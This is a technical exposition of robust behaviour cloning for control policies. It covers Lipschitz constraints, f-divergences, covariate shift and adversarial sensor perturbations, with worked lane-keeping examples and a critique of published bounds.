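# Lipschitz and f-divergence regularisation for robust behaviour cloning

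## Behaviour cloning, perturbed inputs and covariate shift

Behaviour cloning trains a controller by example. A human or machine expert performs a task, producing a record of each situation and the action taken in it. A learning algorithm then fits a function, called the policy, that reproduces those actions. The learner receives no reward and does not try out actions in the environment. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) calls behaviour cloning the simplest form of imitation learning, supervised regression from states to actions, with early demonstrations in autonomous driving and navigation.

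Supervised learning gives reliable predictions only on inputs that resemble the training data, and a deployed policy can easily encounter others. A sensor may misread, or the policy's own mistakes may lead the system to states the expert never visited. Researchers have developed two families of methods to address these problems. Lipschitz regularisation limits how fast the policy's output can change with its input, mainly to handle errors in what the policy observes. Regularisation with an f-divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions, controls which states the policy trains for, mainly to handle demonstrations that come from the wrong states and dynamics that change after training.

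### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car should stay in the middle of its lane. The state s is its distance from the centre line in metres, positive to the right. The action a is the sideways movement that the steering produces over the next step, so the next state is s + a. The expert policy π_E(s) = −0.5s halves the distance at every step, so a car that starts 1 metre out is at 0.5 metres after one step and 0.25 metres after two. This is a closed loop, because each action affects the next state that the policy observes.

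The car receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends within 1 metre of the lane's centre. The discounted return of a policy is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a car that always stays within 1 metre of the centre has a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so discounting at this rate is roughly like limiting the task to 100 steps.

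Behaviour cloning sees none of these rewards. It looks for the policy π that minimises

E over s from d_D of ℓ(π(s), π_E(s)),

where E denotes an average, d_D is the distribution of recorded states and ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with the expert, for example the squared difference between the two actions. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, use the Euclidean distance between actions when the policy is deterministic and a distance between probabilities when it picks at random from a list of actions. In either form the loss has no term for where an action leads.

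A policy does, however, determine which states the car will visit. Its stationary distribution d_π gives the discounted frequency of visits to each state s, which is (1 − γ) times the sum over t of γᵗ times the probability of being in s at step t. Every such distribution satisfies the Bellman flow constraint, under which the probability of a state equals (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there plus γ times the probability of arriving there from the previous step's state. An arbitrary collection of recorded states need not satisfy this constraint.

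### Four problems under one name

The word "robust" covers at least four different problems in this literature, and a defence against one may do nothing for another.

A disturbed observation changes the policy's input but not the true state or the laws of motion. Suppose a car is at 0.2 metres and its satellite receiver reports 0.3. The car then acts on π(ν(s)) instead of π(s), where s is the true state and ν(s) is the misreported one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a car whose location error sends it into a wall.

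A clone's own errors can make it drift away from the states in its training data. Suppose the recordings never go beyond 0.3 metres from the centre. A clone that wanders out to 0.6 metres has no example to copy there, and its next action may take it further still. The sensors and dynamics are fine, but the clone was trained on the expert's state distribution, d_E, and generates its own, d_π, when it acts. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines covariate shift in these terms. Interactive methods reduce it by letting the learner act during training and observe the states it reaches. Behaviour cloning, by definition, does not do this.

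If a camera records more often in some places than in others, the data set contains states in the wrong proportions even though every recorded action is right. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) also call this covariate shift in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, and they distinguish it from changed dynamics and noisy experts. Here the data distribution d_D no longer matches the expert distribution d_E. A clone that makes its few mistakes in under-recorded states can then have a low training loss and still drive badly.

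The dynamics may change after training. If a car is fitted with worn tyres, for example, the same steering command moves it by a different amount. This changes the transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and so changes the distribution of visited states. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary cloning assumes the same dynamics in training and in use. One remedy is distributionally robust training, which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the data. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) defines this set by including every transition function whose next-state probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the original at every state and action, and trains against the worst of them. The learner has to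 do this using only recordings from the original dynamics.

In practice these problems make each other worse. A bad sensor reading causes a bad action, which puts the car in a situation with little training data.

### The bounded adversary and the Lipschitz constant

Zhang and colleagues model disturbed observations with an adversary that picks the worst misreading available, which avoids guessing how a particular sensor will fail. At each state s, the adversary may report any state in B_ε(s), the set of all states within distance ε of s, where ε is the adversary's budget. Its choice is a fixed function of the current state, and it changes only the report, so the car still moves from its true state. Zhang and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from rewards, but the definition applies unchanged to cloning, and Wu and colleagues adopt it there.

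If the adversary in the lane example can shift each reading by up to 0.1 metres, it can hold a car driven by the policy −0.5s at most 0.1 metres off centre in the long run. The policy −1.8s also returns the car to the centre when readings are clean, but it overshoots at every step, ending on the other side with 80% of the previous offset. An adversary that exaggerates every offset by 0.1 metres adds 0.18 metres to each overshoot, and the swings grow towards 0.18/(1 − 0.8) = 0.9 metres. With a budget of 0.12 metres, the swings eventually exceed 1 metre and the car leaves the lane.

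The number that separates the two policies here is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change:

L = the largest value of |π(s) − π(s′)| / |s − s′|.

The Lipschitz constant is global when taken over all pairs of states, and local at s when taken only over states s′ in B_ε(s). Both constants equal 0.5 for the policy −0.5s and 1.8 for −1.8s. The two constants can differ if the steering has a limit, say 1 metre per step. The steeper policy then still has a local constant of 1.8 near the centre, but at 2 metres it is already steering as hard as it can, so its local constant there is 0. Its global constant remains 1.8. For a differentiable policy with several inputs and outputs, the policy Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the state. The largest factor by which the Jacobian at s stretches a small input change is the limit of the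 local constant at s as the neighbourhood shrinks.

A policy with global constant L can change its action by at most Lε when the reading is off by ε. This bound alone does not determine how far the car drifts, since the closed loop turned 0.18 metres of error per step into 0.9 metres of offset. The smallest constant is not the best one either. A policy that never steers has L = 0, so no adversary can change its actions, but it never returns the car to the centre. Zhang and colleagues construct a similar example, a three-state task in which the policy that is best without perturbations gets no reward under attack, while a random policy gets some because false observations cannot affect it. They also prove that in some tasks no single policy is best from every starting state under attack.

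An engineer would like a certificate, which is a proved upper bound on the return that the policy can lose under any perturbation of a stated size. Experiments with attacks can prove that a policy is vulnerable, but they cannot supply this bound, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

Modern cloned policies do badly on such tests. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) attacked five types of policy on three simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin, and fitting a square nut over a rod. The policies worked from camera images, and the attack added one fixed pattern to each view, changing no pixel by more than a sixteenth of its range. The success rates below come from the paper's October 2026 revision. Each is an average over 150 runs, with the rate without the perturbation given first.

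| Policy type | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM (recurrent network) | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BET (transformer) | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

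Implicit behaviour cloning, which selects its action by an iterative procedure, appears robust on the cube task, but it could barely do the can and nut tasks even without perturbations, so its results on those two don't measure robustness. The diffusion and transformer results on the cube varied a great deal between the three random seeds. The can and nut results are fairly clear.

These attacks assumed full access to the policy. When Kalra and colleagues instead applied perturbations made for one type of policy to another, the damage ranged from almost none to complete failure. Random noise within the same limit left the diffusion policy at 0.96 or better on all three tasks. A policy can therefore pass a noise test and still have almost no resistance to the worst perturbation of equal size. This is a reason to define the adversary by its perturbation budget rather than by a typical sensor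 error.

### How small errors compound

Drift needs no adversary. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for a cloned policy worsens with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound compactly. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let the task last T steps, and let the clone choose a different action from the expert with probability e, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

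cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + eT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) informally derives a bound on the policy's expected total loss over T steps. If the policy makes a mistake with probability e at each step, the first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and incurs the maximum loss of 1 on that step and every later one, for a total of T − t + 1. Averaged over when the first mistake occurs, the total loss is at most T, and at most about eT².

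With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the clone agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, and the bound on the extra loss is 0.001 × 100² = 10, out of a possible 100. The sum is about 4.9, because roughly one run in ten contains a mistake and such a run loses about half its steps on average. If the policy lost a single step to each mistake and then recovered, the expected loss would be eT = 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound from 10 to 40 and the sum from 4.9 to 18.8.

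The same quadratic growth occurs with discounting, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces T. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves a bound that grows as 1/(1 − γ)² and gives an example in which the loss grows that fast. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 10,000, the same as for T = 100.

The original example of quadratic growth assumes a learner that errs with probability e, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that actual behaviour cloning would solve that example perfectly after a single demonstration. They then prove a stronger result, that for any learning method there is a task with |S| states on which the expected loss after N demonstrations is of order |S|T²/N, even if the learner can consult the expert while it acts. This is because the learner has no information about what the expert would do, or where its own actions lead, in a state that no demonstration reached. When the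 dynamics are known and the expert is deterministic, their algorithm reduces the T² factor to T^1.5.

These are worst cases over all tasks, and lane keeping is a milder case. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action adds at most u to the remaining cost once the expert takes over, and the clone errs at rate e on the states it visits itself, the extra cost is at most uTe. An expert who halves the offset at each step keeps u small. The condition on e is harder to ensure, because behaviour cloning measures error on the expert's states and does not directly control error on the states the clone visits.

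### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Three of the four problems involve one distribution taking the place of another, so the defences need a way to measure the gap. An f-divergence compares two distributions P and Q through the ratio of their probabilities p(x) and q(x) at each point:

D_f(P ‖ Q) = sum over x of q(x) · f(p(x)/q(x)).

Here f is convex with f(1) = 0 (*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, 2022), so identical distributions have divergence zero. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues list the common choices of f in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019). Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under P of log(p/q). Choosing f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation, half the summed absolute difference in probability, which lies between 0 and 1.

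If P is a pile of sand and Q is the shape the pile should take, the Wasserstein distance, which is not an f-divergence, is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels, under the plan that minimises this total.

Suppose a clone spends half its time at the centre of the lane and half 1 metre to the right, so P = (0.5, 0.5), while the expert spends 90% of its time at the centre and 10% 1 metre to the right, so Q = (0.9, 0.1). The total variation distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The KL divergence of P from Q is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 metres, because 0.4 of the probability has to move 1 metre. If the second position were 10 metres from the centre, the Wasserstein distance would be 4 metres, but the total variation distance and both KL divergences would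 be the same.

Now place all of P at the centre and all of Q one millimetre to the right. No point has positive probability under both.

| Measure | P = (0.5, 0.5), Q = (0.9, 0.1), 1 metre apart | Two point masses 1 millimetre apart |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of P from Q | 0.51 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.4 m | 0.001 m |

The total variation distance between the two point masses is the maximum possible, and it would not change if they were farther apart, because f-divergences ignore the distance between points. This can be an advantage when reweighting recorded data. For instance, requiring a finite KL divergence from the data restricts the worst-case distribution to recorded states.

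Total variation has a serious defect as a measure of the difference between a deterministic policy's actions, because it ignores how far apart they are. Such a policy puts all its probability on one action, so a steering change of a millimetre and a swerve into the next lane both have a total variation of 1. Wu and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues, which limits the loss of return using the total variation between the policy's actions at true and misreported states. For deterministic policies, Wu and colleagues measure the distance between the actions themselves.

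## A Lipschitz limit on a cloned feedback controller

Ruling out steep policies during training is a direct way to limit how much a misread state changes the action. In *Learning Robust Feedback Policies from Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) did this for controllers that copy an expert, then worked out what the limit guarantees once the controller is running. The second part is harder because small errors can still add up in a closed loop, even when the policy's actions barely change. They revised the paper in January 2022 under the title *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

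In control theory, x is the state, u is the action, and the aim is to minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. The system evolves as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). The expert's policy is π\*, and the clone π̂ acts on a reading of the state that may be wrong by up to ζ, which is now the adversary's budget. The largest gap between the clone's action and the expert's is ε.

### The constrained problem

The learner has N recordings of T steps each. Every recording starts at a random point in a ball of radius r around the target state 0, with all points equally likely. The learner then solves

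minimise the average of L(π(x), u) over the recorded pairs (x, u), subject to lip(π) ≤ α,

where L is a strictly convex loss such as the squared difference, lip(π) is the Lipschitz constant of the policy over the ball, and α is a limit that the designer picks. Without the limit this is ordinary behaviour cloning.

The learner can copy the expert exactly if α is at least the expert's own Lipschitz constant, α\*. With a smaller α, no permitted policy matches the expert everywhere. For example, if the lane-keeping expert is −0.5x, the recordings are spread evenly over both sides of the lane, and α = 0.3, then the best permitted clone is −0.3x. It moves a car that is 1 metre from the centre back by 0.3 metres instead of 0.5.

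Many methods add a steepness penalty to the loss, so the final steepness depends on training. A hard constraint sets a limit on steepness in advance, and the guarantees below depend on that limit.

### Solving it on a graph

A computer cannot search over every function on the ball, so Al Makdah and colleagues replace the ball with a finite set of points. The method comes from Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, who developed it for classifiers. (Neural networks with a built-in limit are another option.) The algorithm draws n random points X₁, …, Xₙ from the ball, joins pairs of them by edges, and assigns each recorded state to its nearest point. It then looks for one action ûᵢ per point that minimises the total loss on the recorded actions assigned there, subject to

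|ûᵢ − ûⱼ| ≤ α |Xᵢ − Xⱼ| for every edge.

The loss is strictly convex and the constraints are convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. It is a primal-dual method, which gives each edge a nonnegative multiplier and alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the actions to reduce the loss plus the constraint violations, each weighted by its multiplier. The second raises the multiplier of each edge that violates its constraint and lowers the multiplier of each edge whose constraint has slack, but never below zero.

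Suppose the lane has three points, at −1, 0 and 1 metres, where the expert's actions are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. With α = 0.3, neighbouring actions may differ by at most 0.3. If the algorithm starts from the expert's actions, both pairs of neighbours violate this limit, so their multipliers rise and pull the outer actions towards the middle one. With squared loss, the actions settle at 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Each multiplier is then 2/3, and the pull towards the middle balances the pull back towards the expert's actions.

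The method pulls the policy's outputs at neighbouring points together, much as heat flow evens out the temperatures of touching objects. The Lagrange multiplier on each edge acts as the conductivity of that edge. Krishnan and colleagues prove that in the continuous problem the multiplier is zero wherever the slope is below the limit, so the method smooths the policy only where it would otherwise be too steep.

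Both papers print the penalised term as |ûᵢ − ûⱼ|² − α|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|², but squaring the constraint gives α² in place of α. As printed, the formula enforces a Lipschitz limit of √α. The experiments suggest that this is a misprint. In the linear experiment described below, the measured costs stop changing once α passes 0.51, the expert's Lipschitz constant, whereas under the printed formula they would stop changing at 0.26 (0.51²).

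The algorithm returns actions only at the chosen points, so a controller also needs a rule for the states in between. In a classification example, Krishnan and colleagues gave each test input the value of its nearest point. For a controller, this would make the action jump wherever the nearest point changes, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. Kirszbraun's theorem shows that the actions can in principle be extended to the other states with the same constant α, provided the constraint holds for all pairs of points and not just for near neighbours.

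### From recorded states to all states

A small training loss describes the clone at recorded states. To say anything about the other states, one has to limit how quickly the clone and the expert can diverge between recordings, and the Lipschitz constants do this. Let x be any state in the ball, and suppose that some recorded state lies within distance δ of it. Between the two states the clone's action changes by at most αδ and the expert's by at most α\*δ. If ε_train is the largest gap between clone and expert at any recorded state, then at x

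|π̂(x) − π\*(x)| ≤ (α + α\*)δ + ε_train.

This holds throughout the ball if every state is within δ of a recording. Al Makdah and colleagues bound the probability that this condition fails, and the bound shrinks as N grows. A cruder calculation for the lane illustrates this. Suppose we divide the 2 metres between −1 and 1 into 40 cells of 0.05 metres. A random starting point misses a given cell with probability 39/40, so the chance that N starting points leave some cell empty is at most 40 × (39/40)ᴺ. With N = 300 this bound is about 2%. If no cell is empty, every state is within 0.05 metres of a recording.

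With δ = 0.05 and the expert −0.5x, the error bound depends on α as follows.

| Limit α | Training error | (α + α\*)δ | Bound on the error anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A limit that is too tight prevents the clone from copying the expert, and one that is too loose lets its output vary sharply between the recorded points. The best limit in this example is the expert's own Lipschitz constant, which a designer usually doesn't know.

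This bound is hard to use for two reasons. Training minimises an average loss, but ε_train is a maximum, so one badly copied state can make the bound much looser while hardly changing the loss. The bigger problem is the number of recordings needed. Comparing volumes shows that covering a four-dimensional ball of radius 2 to within 0.1 takes at least (2/0.1)⁴ = 160,000 recorded states, and each extra dimension multiplies this by 20. Longer recordings help less than their length suggests, because a good expert soon brings the system close to the target and then stays in the same small region. The bound seems practical for systems with a few state variables, but hopeless for policies that work from camera images.

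### Staying inside the recorded region

None of this helps if the running system leaves the ball, because the clone has no recordings there. Al Makdah and colleagues give a condition under which the system stays inside. They assume that some Lipschitz policy can bring the system to the target at an exponential rate, that the cost of each step is strongly convex and smooth, and that the expert is optimal for that cost. Strongly convex and smooth means roughly that the cost grows at least as fast as one parabola around the target and no faster than another. The lane-keeping reward, which drops from 1 to 0 at a distance of 1 metre, violates the assumption about cost, and a human driver who is competent but not optimal violates the assumption about the expert.

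Under these assumptions, and a further one that keeps the expert's remaining cost close to a multiple of the squared distance from the target, each step under the expert multiplies that distance by at most some q < 1. The clone's action differs from the expert's by at most αζ because of the misreading and by at most ε because of imperfect copying. If an action error can grow by at most a factor ℓ on its way into the next state, a system inside the ball is at distance qr + ℓ(αζ + ε) or less after one step. It therefore stays in the ball as long as

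αζ + ε ≤ (1 − q) r / ℓ.

The same argument applies to every later step. In the long run, the system is within ℓ(αζ + ε)/(1 − q) of the target.

In the lane example, q = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and r = 1, so αζ + ε must not exceed 0.5. For a perfect copy of the expert with readings off by 0.1 metres, αζ + ε = 0.05 and the long-run bound is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 metres, which equals the drift the adversary could cause earlier. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The steep policy −1.8x violates it, with ε = 1.3 at the edge of the ball, but still kept the car in its lane when readings were off by at most 0.1 metres.

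The result also ensures a small error on the states the clone itself visits, which the linear bound of Ross and colleagues requires and ordinary cloning cannot guarantee. The error stays small because the error bound covers the whole ball and the stability condition keeps the clone inside it. However, the error bound requires dense coverage.

### The cost of copying errors and of noise

Al Makdah and colleagues measure performance with two quantities. The regret R is the largest amount by which the clone's cost exceeds the expert's, across all starting states in the ball, when readings are accurate. The robustness metric S is the largest increase in the clone's cost when readings are wrong instead of accurate.

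For the regret they prove

R ≤ λ/(1 − γ) · [c₁ r √(1 + max(α, α\*)²) ε + ½ c₂ ε²],

where γ is the discount factor and λ is the smoothness constant of the cost. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on ℓ, on γ and on a number Θ that measures how slowly the closed loop forgets a disturbance. If the gap between two trajectories shrinks like Mβᵗ, then Θ = M²/(1 − γβ²). For small ε the bound is proportional to ε, and it vanishes when the clone is exact. It contains 1/(1 − γ) only once, against the square in the general bound for behaviour cloning. With γ = 0.99 that is a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, as long as Θ is moderate. The comparison flatters the new bound somewhat, because ε is the worst error over the ball and the general bound needs only an average.

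The revised paper prints the noise bound as

S ≤ λα/(1 − γ) · [d₁ r α √(1 + α²) ζ + ½ d₂ α² ζ²],

where d₁ = 1 + γΘℓ and d₂ is a similar constant. The accompanying text describes this as linear in the policy's Lipschitz constant. It isn't, because the α in front multiplies another α inside the brackets, so for small α the leading term grows as α².

The proof in the paper's appendix settles which is right. A misreading of size ζ changes the action by at most αζ. This changes the cost of the current step by at most λr√(1 + α²)αζ plus a smaller term in ζ², and it moves the next state by at most ℓαζ, which changes the later costs in proportion. Each leading term contains one α from the change of action, and nothing in the proof supplies the second one. The bound that the proof supports is therefore

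S ≤ λ/(1 − γ) · [d₁ r α √(1 + α²) ζ + ½ d₂ α² ζ²].

That is linear in α when α and ζ are small, and faster than linear when α is large. The first version of the paper had a simpler bound with the Lipschitz constant to the first power, and the description in the text may be left over from that version.

The extra α matters most for gentle policies, since for α below 1 it makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. A counterexample to the printed bound is the one-dimensional system x′ = 0.8x + u with cost ½(x² + u²), γ = 0.5 and the clone u = −0.01x, starting at x = 1 with a constant misreading of −0.1. The misreading adds about 0.00094 to the total cost, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.000035 but is within the proof's bound of 0.0035.

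The corrected bound gives an engineer a useful certificate only if they know λ, ℓ and Θ. The method learns from demonstrations because the dynamics and the cost are unknown. Without further information about the system, a designer knows how the bound depends on α but not how large it is.

### Two simulated vehicles

The revised paper of January 2022 tests the method on two simulated systems. One is a vehicle that follows a reference path in the plane. Its state has four components, the position and velocity errors along two axes, and its action sets the acceleration along each axis. The expert is a linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a sum of squared errors and squared actions. It multiplies the state by a matrix of norm 0.51, so α\* = 0.51. Al Makdah and colleagues trained one clone with α = 1 and another with α = 0.1.

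The clone with α = 1 reproduced the expert exactly, but the clone with α = 0.1 could not match it closely. At two opposite points of the ball, each 2 units from the target, the expert's actions can differ by 2.04, while this clone's can differ by at most 0.4, so the clone's action must be wrong by at least 0.82 at one of the two points.

With accurate readings, the first clone followed the path as well as the expert, and the second did clearly worse. With readings wrong by up to 0.5, the expert and the first clone both followed it less well, while the second did almost as well as before. This is expected because an error of 0.5 can change the second clone's action by at most 0.05 and the expert's by about 0.26.

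Al Makdah and colleagues then varied α and measured R and S. As α rose, R fell and S grew, until both levelled off at α = 0.51. They conclude that performance with accurate readings trades off against robustness to wrong ones. The curves show this for S as they define it. But S is measured relative to each clone's own performance with accurate readings, so a policy that ignores its input has S = 0. Choosing a controller for a noisy setting requires knowing the total cost under noise, which can be higher for a clone with a smaller S.

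The other system is a two-wheeled robot that steers by turning its wheels at different speeds. Its task is to bring a point fixed to its body to the origin. The expert is non-linear and has a Lipschitz constant of 16.65. The clones' Lipschitz constants were limited to α = 50 and α = 0.5. The results had the same pattern. The clone with α = 50 followed the expert's trajectory and, like the expert, performed worse when position readings were off by up to 0.7 and heading readings by up to 1 degree. The clone with α = 0.5 took a different route to the target, and the noise barely affected it.

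The stability theorem does not cover the vehicle experiment, because the theorem's assumptions imply that the expert brings the state closer to the target at every step. Suppose the vehicle has an error of 1 in position and 1 in velocity along the same axis, so its distance from the target state is √2 ≈ 1.414. One step lasts 0.1 time units, so the position error grows to 1.1. A gain of norm 0.51 can reduce the velocity by at most 0.1 × 0.51 × 1.414 = 0.072, to 0.928. The new distance is at least 1.439, so the state has moved away from the target. The expert does reach the target eventually, and the theorem might apply with a different measure of distance, but as the theorem stands, the experiment illustrates the trade-off without testing the stability guarantee.

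### When a smaller limit makes things worse

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, also proved a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, for controllers that estimate the state from a learned reading of a sensor such as a camera. Krishnan and colleagues showed for supervised learning that any required level of accuracy sets a minimum on the Lipschitz constant. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, later quantified the trade-off in linear-quadratic control. They considered a robust controller designed for a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances, and bounded how much worse it performs than the ordinary optimal controller when the worst case does not occur. The upper bound is small when the actions can move the system easily in every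 direction, and the lower bound is large when disturbances can push the system far while the ordinary controller is running.

When both controllers see the state exactly, the adversary that Lee and colleagues study pushes the state, not the measurement of it. In one dimension, their robust controller has a larger gain than the ordinary one because it must correct these pushes more strongly. A Lipschitz limit below α\* instead lowers the gain, so which controller is robust depends on the kind of disturbance.

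Even against false readings alone, a lower gain is not always safer. The following example does not come from any of these papers, but it is short enough to check by hand. Let the state be a single number that changes according to

x′ = a·x − k(x + d),

where a is now a fixed property of the system, k is the gain of the clone and d is a constant error in the reading. The clone's Lipschitz constant is k. If the system settles, it settles where x′ = x, at a distance of k/(1 − a + k) times d from the target.

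With a = 0.8, the system returns to the target by itself, and the steady-state error is k/(0.2 + k) times d. With a = 1.2, it diverges unless the controller acts, and the steady-state error is k/(k − 0.2) times d.

| Gain k | Steady-state error, a = 0.8 | Steady-state error, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80d | 1.33d |
| 0.5 | 0.71d | 1.67d |
| 0.3 | 0.60d | 3.00d |
| 0.2 | 0.50d | grows without limit |
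| 0.1 | 0.33d | grows without limit |

Lowering the gain always helps in the stable system, but in the unstable one, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the error from 1.67d to 3d, and at 0.2 or below the controller can no longer stabilise the system. A weaker controller responds less to the false reading, but it also corrects the resulting drift less, and here the second effect is stronger. If the false reading is constant, raising the gain keeps helping until k reaches 2.2, where the controller overcorrects so much that the system no longer settles. If the reading error can change sign from step to step, the best gain is k = 1.2. For an expert with gain 0.5, there is no trade-off in either case, because a lower limit makes the clone both a worse copy and more sensitive to noise.

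This could not have shown up with either simulated vehicle. Without control, the first keeps its velocity, so its position error grows linearly, not exponentially, and the second stands still. A balancing robot or an unstable aircraft would be a harder test.

The theorems allow for this effect, but it is easy to miss because it enters the noise bound through Θ, which depends on the clone. With a = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces α but raises Θ from 1.9 to 5.0, so the leading term of the corrected bound rises by 15%. Treating Θ as a constant would wrongly suggest that this term falls.

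The stability condition handles the example exactly. Suppose the expert has gain k_E, at most 1.2, and the limit forces the clone down to a gain k. Then ε = (k_E − k)r at the edge of the ball, and the expert multiplies the distance by q = 1.2 − k_E at each step. The condition αζ + ε ≤ (1 − q)r becomes

kζ + (k_E − k)r ≤ (k_E − 0.2)r, or kζ ≤ (k − 0.2)r.

For k above 0.2, this requires that the steady-state error, kζ/(k − 0.2), fit inside the ball. For k at or below 0.2, no ball is large enough. Lowering the limit reduces αζ but can increase ε by more, so a designer who wants to tighten the limit on an unstable system has to check their sum. The limit constrains only how steep the clone is and doesn't ensure that its slope matches the expert's. Other methods train for that match directly.

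## A global Lipschitz network with a certified loss of return

Al Makdah and colleagues limit the clone's actions at a finite set of points, so their guarantee needs recordings that cover the whole state space. Wu and colleagues instead limit the weights of a neural network. This limit holds for every input, even those far from any recording, and leads to a certificate on the return.

### Limiting a network layer by layer

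Each layer of a fully connected network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights Wᵢ, adds a fixed vector, and applies an activation function to each resulting number. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which never moves two numbers further apart. Only the matrices can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose we measure a difference by the largest change in any one coordinate. A matrix then magnifies it by at most ‖Wᵢ‖∞, the largest sum of absolute values along any row. Through all M layers, the difference grows by at most

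K = ‖W₁‖∞ × ‖W₂‖∞ × … × ‖W_M‖∞.

K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *LiST* (2026), a training method for classifiers, also uses a product of layer constants, because computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

The bound can be loose even for tiny networks. A network can compute the lane-keeping policy −0.5s with two hidden units, one for the positive part of s and the other for the negative part. The last layer combines them with weights −0.5 and 0.5. The largest absolute row sum is 1 in both layers, so their product K is 1, but the true constant is 0.5. K is too large because it includes the weights of both units, although only one is active at a time. Adding a layer that recombines the two parts and splits them again doubles K to 2 without changing the policy.

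To control K, Wu and colleagues use weight normalisation, in a form they take from Liu and colleagues (2022). Every layer gets a trainable number cᵢ, and the network uses the rescaled matrix

Ŵᵢ = Wᵢ · softplus(cᵢ) / ‖Wᵢ‖∞, where softplus(c) = ln(1 + eᶜ).

The softplus function is always positive, so no layer shrinks to nothing. Each rescaled matrix has norm softplus(cᵢ) exactly, and K is the product of these values. Liu and colleagues wanted the smoothest possible function and penalised K itself. Wu and colleagues want a policy that can still copy the expert, so they add a penalty that acts only above a target K\*:

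λ · max(K − K\*, 0).

Training only fits the expert's actions unless K exceeds the target. The penalty then pushes K down, and the reduction can be split among the layers in any way.

The limit on K is soft. Wu and colleagues set λ = 0.001 and compare it to a learning rate, but it also determines whether K stays within the limit. If raising K by one unit lowers the fitting loss by more than 0.001, the best solution has a K above the target. A certificate must therefore use the trained network's K, which is easy to compute from the final weights.

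### From a changed action to a lost return

Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from state s when readings are accurate, and Ṽ(s) the return when the adversary chooses the readings. The certificate has to bound V(s) − Ṽ(s) for every starting state and every adversary within budget.

Wu and colleagues derive theirs from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. Let Q̃(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and facing the adversary from the next step on. Now compare a run in which the adversary starts at step t with one in which it starts at step t + 1. Nothing differs before step t. At step t the policy sees the false reading ν(s) in the first run and the true state s in the second. The expected difference in return is γᵗ times the difference in the average of Q̃ under the two resulting choices of action. Adding these differences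 over all steps turns a run with the adversary always present into a run without it:

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E over s from d_π of [average of Q̃(s, a) for a from π(s) − average of Q̃(s, a) for a from π(ν(s))].

Here d_π(s) is the discounted frequency with which the undisturbed policy visits state s when it starts from s₀: d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s | s₀, π). The equation is exact and reduces a question about whole runs to one about single decisions.

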